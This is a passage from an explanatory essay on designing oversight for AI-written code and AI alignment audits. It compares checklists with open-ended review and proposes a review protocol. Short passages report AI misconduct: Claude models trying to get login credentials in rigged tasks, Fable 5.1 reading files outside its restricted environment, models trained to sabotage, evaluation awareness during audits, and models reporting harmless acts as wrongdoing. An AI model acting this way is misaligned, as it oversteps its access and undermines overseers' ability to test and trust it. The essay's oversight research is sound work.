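Human peer reviewers seem to have the opposite problem of rarely noticing the same things. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, analyzed reviews of 298 papers that two separate committees assessed for the 2021 NeurIPS conference. On average, a paper's reviewers raised 27 distinct issues, and 81 percent of issues were each raised by only one reviewer. The researchers used the number of issues raised once or twice to estimate that one reviewer raises about 6 percent of the issues that a very large group of similar reviewers would raise. A paper's score therefore depends a lot on who reviews it.

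A shared checklist directs reviewers to the same issues, so their scores should vary less. But it may also push all of the scores in the same direction. Liu and colleagues measure the error of a committee's average score against the average that all eligible reviewers would give without a checklist:

error = variance / *m* + bias².

Here *m* is the number of reviewers on the committee, and variance measures how much individual scores for the same paper differ. Bias is the difference between the average score with the checklist and the average without it. Adding reviewers reduces the first term but not the second, because every reviewer shares the bias. Without a checklist, the bias is zero by definition. The checklist therefore helps only when

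*m* < (variance without it − variance with it) / bias².

To test this, Liu and colleagues built a checklist of 100 questions from earlier reviews, using only criticisms that a reader could check against the paper. One question was whether a paper compares its method with suitable alternatives. AI agents then acted as reviewers for 30 papers from NeurIPS and 30 from ICLR, another machine learning conference, and scored each paper from 1 to 10.

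| | NeurIPS | ICLR |
|---|---|---|
| Variance without the checklist | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Variance with the checklist | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Squared bias from the checklist | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Change in error for a committee of three | −58% | −21% |
| Committee size at which reviewers without the checklist catch up | about 10 | 5 |

Most committees have three or four reviewers, so by this measure a checklist would help them. NeurIPS's official checklist reduced the variance as much as the new checklist did but added more bias. For a single reviewer, the error was 0.25 with the official checklist, 0.21 with the new one, and 0.82 with no checklist.

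The simulation favors the checklist in one respect, because it restricted what the agents without the checklist could look for. To imitate people's limited attention, the researchers gave each of these agents one subject area and ten specific points within it, and let it add up to two issues from the same area. The test therefore compares one broad shared list with many different narrow lists. The agents' scores varied about as much as those of a real NeurIPS committee, so the amount of disagreement is plausible, but the papers that most divided the agents were not the same ones that most divided people.

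The researchers also ran a study with 20 people. Each ranked two sets of three NeurIPS papers, one set with the checklist already filled in by an AI model and the other without it. The correct ranking was based on the papers' average scores at NeurIPS. Participants put 22 percent of pairs in the wrong order with the checklist and 48 percent without it, which is close to guessing. Both variance and bias fell, so there was no trade-off between them in this study. However, participants saw the AI's assessment of each paper as well as the checklist questions, and they might have done just as well with an ordinary AI review.

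The main limitation is that Liu and colleagues measure error against the average opinion of reviewers without a checklist, because nobody can observe a paper's true quality. A checklist that reveals a real flaw most reviewers overlook therefore counts as biased. Suppose a paper has a fatal flaw that only one reviewer in 20 notices. That reviewer would give it a 2 and the other 19 would give it a 6, for an average of 5.8. Without a checklist, a single reviewer's average squared error is 0.76. If a checklist leads everyone to notice the flaw and give the paper a 2, the squared error rises to 3.8², or about 14, all of it counted as bias, even though every reviewer is now right.

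The study's data suggest that agreement between reviewers should not be taken as proof that a criticism is correct. The researchers had an AI model check criticisms of 101 papers against the published versions. Criticisms raised by both committees were no more likely to be judged correct than those raised by only one, although authors may have fixed some problems before publication. The senior reviewers who summarized each committee's discussion mentioned 6 percent of the issues raised by one reviewer and 57 percent of those raised by three or more, and they were no more likely to mention an issue if it was correct.

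Liu and colleagues' result is therefore about making decisions less dependent on chance, and doesn't show whether a checklist helps a committee find more flaws. Their checklist also can't include any kind of flaw that earlier reviewers never raised.

### What the experiments measured

The break-even share varies widely across the few studies that measured both listed and unlisted flaws. It was about 12 percent for Kämmer and colleagues' lists of diagnoses and about 75 percent for the marks on mammograms. It could be close to zero for the scenarios given to readers of software specifications, because those readers didn't seem to miss any more of the defects the scenarios left out.

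Studies that measure only listed flaws are easier to run, partly because hospital records can supply the comparison. *Missed and Detected Incidental Breast Cancers on Contrast Enhanced Chest CT* examined 84 breast cancers that were visible on chest scans taken before the diagnosis. Radiologists had mentioned only 36 percent of them in their original reports. Three radiologists who reread scans knowing that the patients were later diagnosed with breast cancer were 81 to 90 percent accurate. The comparison does not show whether these three overlooked anything elsewhere on the scans.

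The table groups the main experiments by what they measured. It omits the fraud studies and the work by Liu and colleagues, which measured ratings, not flaws found.

| Measured | Experiment | Reviewers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed flaws | Brain scans, described by Hults and colleagues | Radiologists | Found lesions in 65% of patients in routine readings, 93% when told what to look for |
| Listed flaws | Braz and colleagues | Programmers | Found 12% with no special instruction, 54% when asked for security problems; checklists made no significant difference |
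| Listed flaws | Zubeldia and colleagues | AI models | Found 1 to 40 points more with detailed instructions than with one sentence |
| Listed flaws | Peng and colleagues | AI model (Qwen 2.5) | Found 41% with an open request, 31% with a list |
| Unlisted flaws | Drew, Võ and Wolfe | Radiologists | 17% noticed a gorilla while looking for nodules |
| Unlisted flaws | Yanai and Lercher | Students | 64% noticed a gorilla without hypotheses, 26% with them |
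| Unlisted flaws | Shin | AI models | Reported nearly all emergencies when asked for all findings, 8% to 53% when asked about a nodule |
| Both | Williams and colleagues | Radiologists | 97% noticed a breast mass when the form named it, 34% when marking nodules; no open-ended group |
| Both | Porter, Votta and Basili | Students | Scenarios helped with the assigned class of defect, with no detected loss on others |
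| Both | Kämmer and colleagues | Medical students | Accuracy rose 23 points when the diagnosis was listed and fell 3 when it wasn't; the fall could be chance |
| Both | Alberdi and colleagues (2008) | Mammogram readers | Noted 1.6 points more of the marked signs and 4.7 fewer of the unmarked ones |
| Total only | Akinola and Osofisan | Students | Found 46% without a checklist, 33% with one |
| Total only | Tufano and colleagues | Programmers | Found a median of 50% with or without ChatGPT's review |
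| Total only | Alharbi | AI models | Found 12% when asked for a review, 22% with specific checks |

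## How should an oversight protocol combine lists and open-ended review?

A good protocol would probably begin with open-ended review, then have other reviewers check the list one item at a time, and finally test which of the reported flaws are real. Experiments support several of these steps separately, but the combination is a proposal, so a team that adopts it should measure how many unlisted flaws the protocol still misses.

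### A protocol for one large code change

Suppose an AI agent at the accounting software company has rewritten the invoicing system. The change is 6,000 lines long and has six parts of about 1,000 lines each. The company's list has ten items. The company has 12 hours of programmers' time and 120 model calls available for the review. Each call is a separate request to an AI model, which has no memory of the other calls.

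| Step | Programmers' hours | Model calls | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Open-ended review by people and models who haven't seen the list | 4 | 14 | Inferred |
| 2. List review by others, one procedure at a time | 2 | 60 | Partly tested |
| 3. A last search for anything else | 1 | 6 | Inferred; a question alone looks weak |
| 4. Checking which reports are real | 4 | 40 | Partly tested |
| 5. Updating the list | 1 | 0 | Mostly untested |

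The division of hours and calls is a guess, and the company should revise it once it has measurements of its own.

In step 1, a programmer spends four hours on the 1,200 lines where mistakes would do the most harm, such as those that move money or select customer records. The programmer writes down every suspected flaw before seeing the list or any AI comments. Two models from different companies also review each of the six parts and then the whole change, with instructions to report anything wrong.

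The open-ended review comes first because lists and AI comments can steer a search, but the evidence on order is limited. Studies of diagnostic checklists disagree about whether to read the list before or after forming a judgment. Looking first wasn't enough for mammogram readers, but they didn't have to write down their findings before they saw the software's marks.

In step 2, a second programmer and model instances with fresh contexts work from the list. (A context is everything a model receives as input when it answers, including its own earlier output.) Separating the two reviews prevents the list from steering the open-ended one. It also gives the company a mixed pair of reviewers, which does reasonably well even if nobody knows what share of the flaws is on the list. The nearest direct evidence is Shin's experiment, in which a second, open-ended critic found every emergency that focused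 radiology reports had left out. Shin didn't test whether one model could do both jobs in the same context.

Each call covers one item and one part of the code, so ten items and six parts take 60 calls. Putting five items in each call would take only 12, but the judgments would probably be worse. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked AI judges whether pieces of AI work met particular criteria, and compared the answers with human verdicts. Some of the pieces were full records of coding agents' sessions, which averaged about 49,000 tokens (words or parts of words). When a call contained four or five criteria instead of one, all six models tested were less accurate on the coding sessions, often by more than ten percentage points. On research reports, which were about a seventh as long, the changes were small and mixed. The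 study's strongest models weren't included in this test, and they might lose less accuracy.

Each item should give a procedure instead of a label. For example, instead of "Unsafe database queries", an item might read, "Find every database query in this part. For each one, identify the line that limits the results to the user's own company. Report any query that has no such line." The use of procedures is the best-tested feature of the protocol, since they helped both iCodeReviewer and human inspectors more than plain lists did. But guided checklists can take people much longer, so the second programmer spends the two hours only on items that require knowledge the models lack, such as what another team's software expects.

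A procedure should also define what counts as a failure and when the item doesn't apply. Peng, Qi and colleagues found that leading judges commonly accepted partial evidence as meeting a whole criterion, or added requirements that the criterion didn't contain. On coding sessions, GPT-5.4 tended to be too strict, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 tended to be too lenient.

### The last question and the false alarms

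Many checklists end with a question about anything else that might be wrong. This question adds little work, but it is probably too weak to replace an open-ended review. Yanai and Lercher's students who had hypotheses to test often missed the gorilla despite such a question, and people underestimated what was missing from a fault tree despite its "All Other Problems" heading. Reviewers may have run out of time when they reach the question, or may feel that the search is over.

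Step 3 makes the question a separate task with its own time. Each programmer spends half an hour on code that no report mentions. Six fresh model calls each receive one part of the code with the existing reports about it, and look for serious problems missing from those reports. Shin's critic did well at a similar job, though the flaws it had to find were easy to recognize. The earlier reports may influence a reviewer who sees them, so this search can't replace step 1.

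Suppose the reviewers have now raised 40 different suspected bugs. Checking them all at ten minutes each would take almost seven hours, and the programmers have four. In step 4, a model from a different company than the model that raised the report first tries to write a test that fails because of the bug. Say this succeeds for 16 reports. A programmer spends five minutes checking that each of these tests is fair, which leaves 160 minutes, enough to check 16 of the other 24 reports.

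To choose among those, the company can use the formula by Trębacz and colleagues for the value of a reported bug. A report is worth checking if the probability that it is real exceeds

(*c* + *f*) / (*b* + *f*),

where *c* is the cost of checking it, *f* is the extra cost of a false alarm, and *b* is what a real bug would cost if nobody caught it. With the earlier figures of 10, 10 and 30 minutes, the threshold is 50 percent. For a data leak that would take ten hours to clean up, it is about 3 percent. The programmers should therefore check even doubtful reports of serious flaws before likely reports of trivial ones. They should also choose two of the 16 reports at random from those they would otherwise discard, to learn over time how many real bugs the rule throws away.

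The formula needs a probability, and asking the same model repeatedly gives only a rough estimate. Peng, Qi and colleagues found that taking the majority of a judge's repeated answers improved accuracy, but most of the gain came within three to five votes. More votes can't correct a mistake the model makes every time.

Using a different model helps more with such mistakes. The researchers compared the errors of three leading judges on coding sessions and found an average overlap of 20.6 percent, which they call surprisingly low. But if this is the share of two judges' combined errors that both made, it is still about three times what independent errors would produce, by a rough calculation. Agreement between two models is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. A failing test is stronger evidence, but tests miss some flaws, such as code that is hard to understand.

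### Measuring what the protocol misses

To measure how well the protocol works, a colleague who isn't reviewing the change plants 20 flaws in it and removes them before it goes live. Eight are of kinds on the list, and the other 12 are not. The unlisted flaws should come from the company's past bugs, because someone inventing flaws may think mainly of the kinds already on the list.

The company should report separate detection rates for listed and unlisted flaws. If the protocol finds seven of the eight listed flaws and six of the 12 unlisted ones, the rates are 88 and 50 percent. The rate for unlisted flaws is very uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 21 to 79 percent. After ten such changes, with 60 of 120 unlisted flaws found, the interval would narrow to about 41 to 59 percent. Recording which step found each flaw also helps the company see where it is wasting time. For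 example, it can drop step 3 if that step never finds a flaw that steps 1 and 2 missed.

AI companies also use planted flaws to test their audits. Anthropic trained models to sabotage the company overtly and found that its pre-deployment audit can catch such models, though a model that hides its sabotage would presumably be harder to catch.

Planted flaws show how well reviewers search, but not how many real bugs remain. Capture-recapture estimates the number remaining from the overlap between reviewers' findings. Ecologists use the method to estimate animal populations, by marking the animals they catch and seeing how many of them turn up in a second catch. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) explains that in code review the method requires three counts: the defects found only by the first reviewer, only by the second, and by both.

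Suppose the programmer and one of the models reviewed the same 1,200 lines in step 1. The programmer found ten real bugs and the model found 12, including six of the programmer's. The model therefore found 60 percent of the programmer's bugs. If it also found 60 percent of all the bugs, there must be 20:

*N* = *n*₁*n*₂ / *m* = 10 × 12 / 6 = 20,

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers each reviewer found and *m* is the number both found. Together they found 16 different bugs, so about four remain. With such small numbers, statisticians often prefer Chapman's version,

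*N* = (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1) / (*m* + 1) − 1,

which gives 19.4.

Both formulas assume that every counted bug is real, that the code doesn't change between the reviews, and that someone can tell when two reports describe the same bug. They also assume that the second reviewer is no more likely to find a bug the first one found than any other bug, which is often false. Suppose that ten of 20 bugs are easy and ten are hard, and that each reviewer finds 90 percent of the easy ones and 10 percent of the hard ones. On average, each finds ten bugs, 8.2 of which the other also finds. The first formula then gives a total of about 12. Together the reviewers have found almost that many, so the code looks nearly clean, but about eight bugs remain.

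Reviewers who divide the work cause the opposite error, an estimate that is too high. If each finds 80 percent of the bugs in their own half and 20 percent of those in the other half, they have only 3.2 bugs in common on average, and the estimate is 31 instead of 20. The company should therefore compare two open-ended reviewers, not two who were looking for different things. Since AI reviewers tend to miss the same flaws, it is safest to treat the estimate as a minimum.

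More elaborate versions of capture-recapture allow for differences between bugs, between reviewers, or both, according to *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018). They need more data, and *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) puts the minimum for suitable estimates at four inspectors. Extra model calls could supply four reviewers cheaply, but if the models share blind spots, the estimate of remaining bugs would still be too low.

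The method can also give a precise-looking answer when there is almost no information. *Context Engineering* (2026), a guide to working with AI, describes a case in which one reviewer found 12 defects in work that Claude had built, none of which Claude had noticed. The ordinary formula would divide by zero. Chapman's version estimates 12 defects in total, which implies that none remain. But Claude found no defects, so its results give no indication of how thorough the other reviewer was.

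After release, users' reports can provide another check. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (2026) estimates how often users run into unreported bugs by dividing the number of bugs reported exactly once by the total number of reports. Five such bugs in 50 reports give an estimate of 10 percent. In a simulation with 20 equally common bugs and 25 reports, the average estimate was 29 percent and the true figure was 28 percent. The estimate is an upper bound only on average, and it fell below the true figure in almost half of the simulated samples. It is also of little use for security holes, which ordinary users rarely trigger and attackers look for.

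### Building and maintaining the list

The most obvious items for a list are past failures and anything that open-ended review turns up. Anthropic gives an example in its *System Card* (2026), which reports tests of Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model. While reading training records, researchers noticed that some tasks began at a login screen but gave the model no password, and that training rewarded it for guessing common passwords. They built an evaluation for this behavior and found that all the Claude models they tested tried to obtain login credentials in every such task. They then examined all their computer-use environments, flagged about half for rewarding or allowing cheating, and temporarily removed those from future training.

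Anthropic had checked new environments before using them, but with older models that couldn't find some of the tricks. It also hadn't rechecked old environments after improving its checks. A software company could make the same mistake if it applied each new list item only to future changes. When step 1 finds a new kind of bug, someone should write a procedure for detecting it and run that procedure on code that has already passed review.

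A list that only grows soon requires too many calls. With 400 items, step 2 would take 2,400. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) examines which criteria to keep, using legal and business reviews for company mergers and similar deals. The paper's system generated between 336 and 478 possible criteria for each of four test tasks, and these covered 87.6 percent of the criteria that senior professionals had written. When the system had to choose 60 without seeing the professionals' lists, coverage fell to 34.9 percent. A selection made with knowledge of those lists reached 87.6 percent within the same limit, so the drop came from the system's choices.

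The ranking method explains part of this failure. It ranked criteria higher when they resembled many others in the pool, so it could fill the list with near-duplicates and leave out a rare but important check. Karkehabadi and colleagues suggest judging each candidate by what it adds to those already chosen. For the invoicing list, a third item about personal data in logs might catch fewer problems than a first item about rounding.

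The experiment also suggests that new items can be found by searching the documents in a new way, such as going through every contractual obligation or following each company across several documents. This raised coverage by 6 to 10 percentage points, while generating more criteria with the existing methods added at most 1.5. A programming team might learn more by going through past customer complaints, or by tracing each invoice amount from entry to payment, than by asking a model for 50 more bug types. The evidence is limited because the experiment had only four test tasks, an AI model decided which criteria matched, and the professionals' lists may have had gaps.

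Some gaps in a list concern how its items fit together. The invoicing list might forbid customer data in logs but also require that support staff be able to trace a failed payment from the logs. If a change satisfies the second rule by breaking the first, an AI judge that has to approve or reject it must decide which rule matters more, and may do so without telling anyone.

*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models follow an instruction not to choose a winner when criteria conflict. The researchers gave six models the correct results for pairs of answers on five criteria, and told them not to choose if each answer was better on some criterion. The models handled all the other cases correctly, but in the 1,345 conflicts they chose a winner 9 to 81 percent of the time, depending on the model. In 577 cases, a model made the same choice after the researchers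 swapped the order of the answers. All of those choices favored the answer that won on more criteria, although the instructions had explicitly forbidden deciding that way.

These six models weren't using step-by-step reasoning, and three models that did use it broke the rule only twice in 9,720 judgments. But good reasoning can't supply a rule that the rubric leaves out. When the instructions didn't say how to settle conflicts, GPT-6.1 Sol chose a winner in 176 of 400 conflicts, and in 119 of those it didn't state the assumption behind its choice. When the instructions included an explicit rule, it never chose a winner.

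Pan and colleagues recommend stating how to settle a conflict between criteria or leaving it undecided. The company could write that customer privacy comes before easy tracing, or have the judge send such cases to a programmer. A stated rule still depends on the judge reading each criterion correctly. The researchers also tested 23 pairs of real answers on which four human raters agreed that the criteria conflicted. Even with the rule, GPT-6.1 Sol chose a winner in 16 of 45 judgments because it scored the individual criteria differently from the raters.

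If the coding agent can read the list, it may learn to satisfy the items without becoming more careful. The company can rotate the items, much as Rubric Dropout does during training, or withhold some. It should still publish items that contain facts the agent needs, such as a name that another service relies on. If violations of the published items become rare but violations of the withheld ones don't, the agent has probably adapted to the list.

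Withholding items helps less if the system can tell it is being tested. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 percent of Claude Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts scored high on evaluation awareness, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. A high score means that the model's internal activity suggested it was treating the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice. The post points out that Anthropic doesn't report how much the awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction. Reviewing real code avoids part of this problem, since the agent wrote the change as ordinary work. But an AI reviewer might recognize planted flaws and search harder than usual, which would make its detection rate look too high.

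### How alignment audits mix the two

Alignment audits, which look for harmful or deceptive behavior in a model before a company releases it, already combine lists with open investigation. Petri, a tool Anthropic released in October 2025, starts from written descriptions of situations to explore. An AI auditor plays out each situation with the model under test, inventing users and tools as it goes, and an AI judge scores the transcript on a fixed set of dimensions, such as deception. Anthropic acknowledges that reducing behavior to numbers loses information, and says the tool is most valuable when researchers also read the transcripts carefully.

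One early finding shows how open exploration can lead to directed tests. While running 111 varied scenarios, researchers saw models try to report apparent wrongdoing by the fictional companies they worked for. The researchers then changed one feature of the scenarios at a time. Models reported more when they had more freedom to act, when the company's leaders were involved, and when the wrongdoing was more serious. Some models also tried to report harmless acts, such as putting sugar in candy.

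Bloom, which Anthropic researchers released two months later, is closer to directed review. A researcher specifies one behavior, and the tool measures how often and how severely it occurs in automatically generated scenarios (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, *Bloom*, 2025). The tool reliably distinguished ordinary models from models that the team had deliberately made misaligned. This is a planted-flaw test, but it covers only listed flaws, because the researcher has to name the behavior first.

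In 2026, Anthropic built Bloom into the third version of Petri so researchers can follow a broad search with a closer look at one behavior. It also handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so others would regard the results as neutral. Petri needs new scenarios regularly because, as Anthropic has noted, tests can leak into new models' training data or become too easy. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios, and Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* now includes more than 170.

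The company's own audits are much larger. For Mythos 5.1, an AI investigator conducted about 4,100 sessions based on about 2,100 scenarios, most of them written by hand. A judge scored every session on several dozen dimensions, even those that seemed irrelevant to it. The scenarios and scoring dimensions thus came from lists, while the investigator's work within each session was open-ended. One dimension, "misaligned behavior", covers many kinds of concerning conduct, so the judge can use it to record problems that the others miss. Experts also read hundreds of transcripts.

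This audit still missed some problems. Anthropic says that outside evaluators caught several recent incidents that its internal evaluations did not. In one, a partner found that Fable 5.1 had read files outside the restricted environment it was supposed to work in. The partner then searched its older records and found that Fable 5 had done the same. In response, Anthropic added measures to its audit, including one for such escapes.

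The company also publishes a list of the audit's likely blind spots, including very long tasks, groups of AI agents working together, non-English conversations, and tasks that are impossible without breaking the rules. Impossible tasks have since received more attention. The contents list in Mowshowitz (2026), *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the next system card, includes a section on them.

Anthropic used something like a fresh open-ended critic on the audit report. It gave Claude Mythos 5 a draft and access to internal discussions, and asked whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything important. It told the model not to read discussions of earlier reviews of this kind, so that they wouldn't influence it. Mythos 5 judged the draft accurate but said that the list of blind spots left out some gaps known inside the company, such as thin coverage of certain rare but serious behaviors.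 Anthropic replied that no feasible number of sessions could measure such rare behaviors well.

### Mostly fixed or mostly open?

One reason to rely mainly on fixed lists is that they make results easier to compare. Anthropic says its audit scores are hard to interpret on their own and are useful mainly for comparing models. It was able to report that Mythos 5.1 behaved slightly worse overall than Claude Opus 5 and better than Mythos 5 because it tested all three the same way. If each model had faced a different investigation, differences in the results might have come from the investigators rather than the models.

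Fixed lists can also be cheaper, since a weaker model may be able to answer a narrow question about a short piece of code. They also make people accountable, because if a data leak reaches customers, the company can look up whether anyone checked for it and who approved the result. An open-ended review that reports nothing leaves no record of what the reviewer considered. With a list, the programmers who supervise the coding agent also know in advance what standard its work has to meet.

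Supporters of mostly open review can reply that a list covers failures somebody has already thought of, while the most harmful ones may be new. The incidents that outside testers caught at Anthropic support this. Open review also gives an adaptive system fewer known checks to evade. The best models may also need lists less. GPT-5.5 gained almost nothing from long instructions when it reviewed astrophysics papers, although it gained more on machine learning papers.

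A team can keep much of the comparability by dividing the list into a fixed core and a changing part, and reporting the two separately. How much effort the list deserves depends on how much it adds, which the company can measure with the planted flaws. Reviewers work without the list in step 1, so the company can count how many of the planted flaws that are on the list they find anyway. If they find 80 percent and step 2 raises this only to 85, most of the 60 calls in step 2 would be better used for open-ended review. If they find 30 percent and step 2 raises this to 85, the list is worth the 60 calls, and the company should look for more items like the ones that worked.
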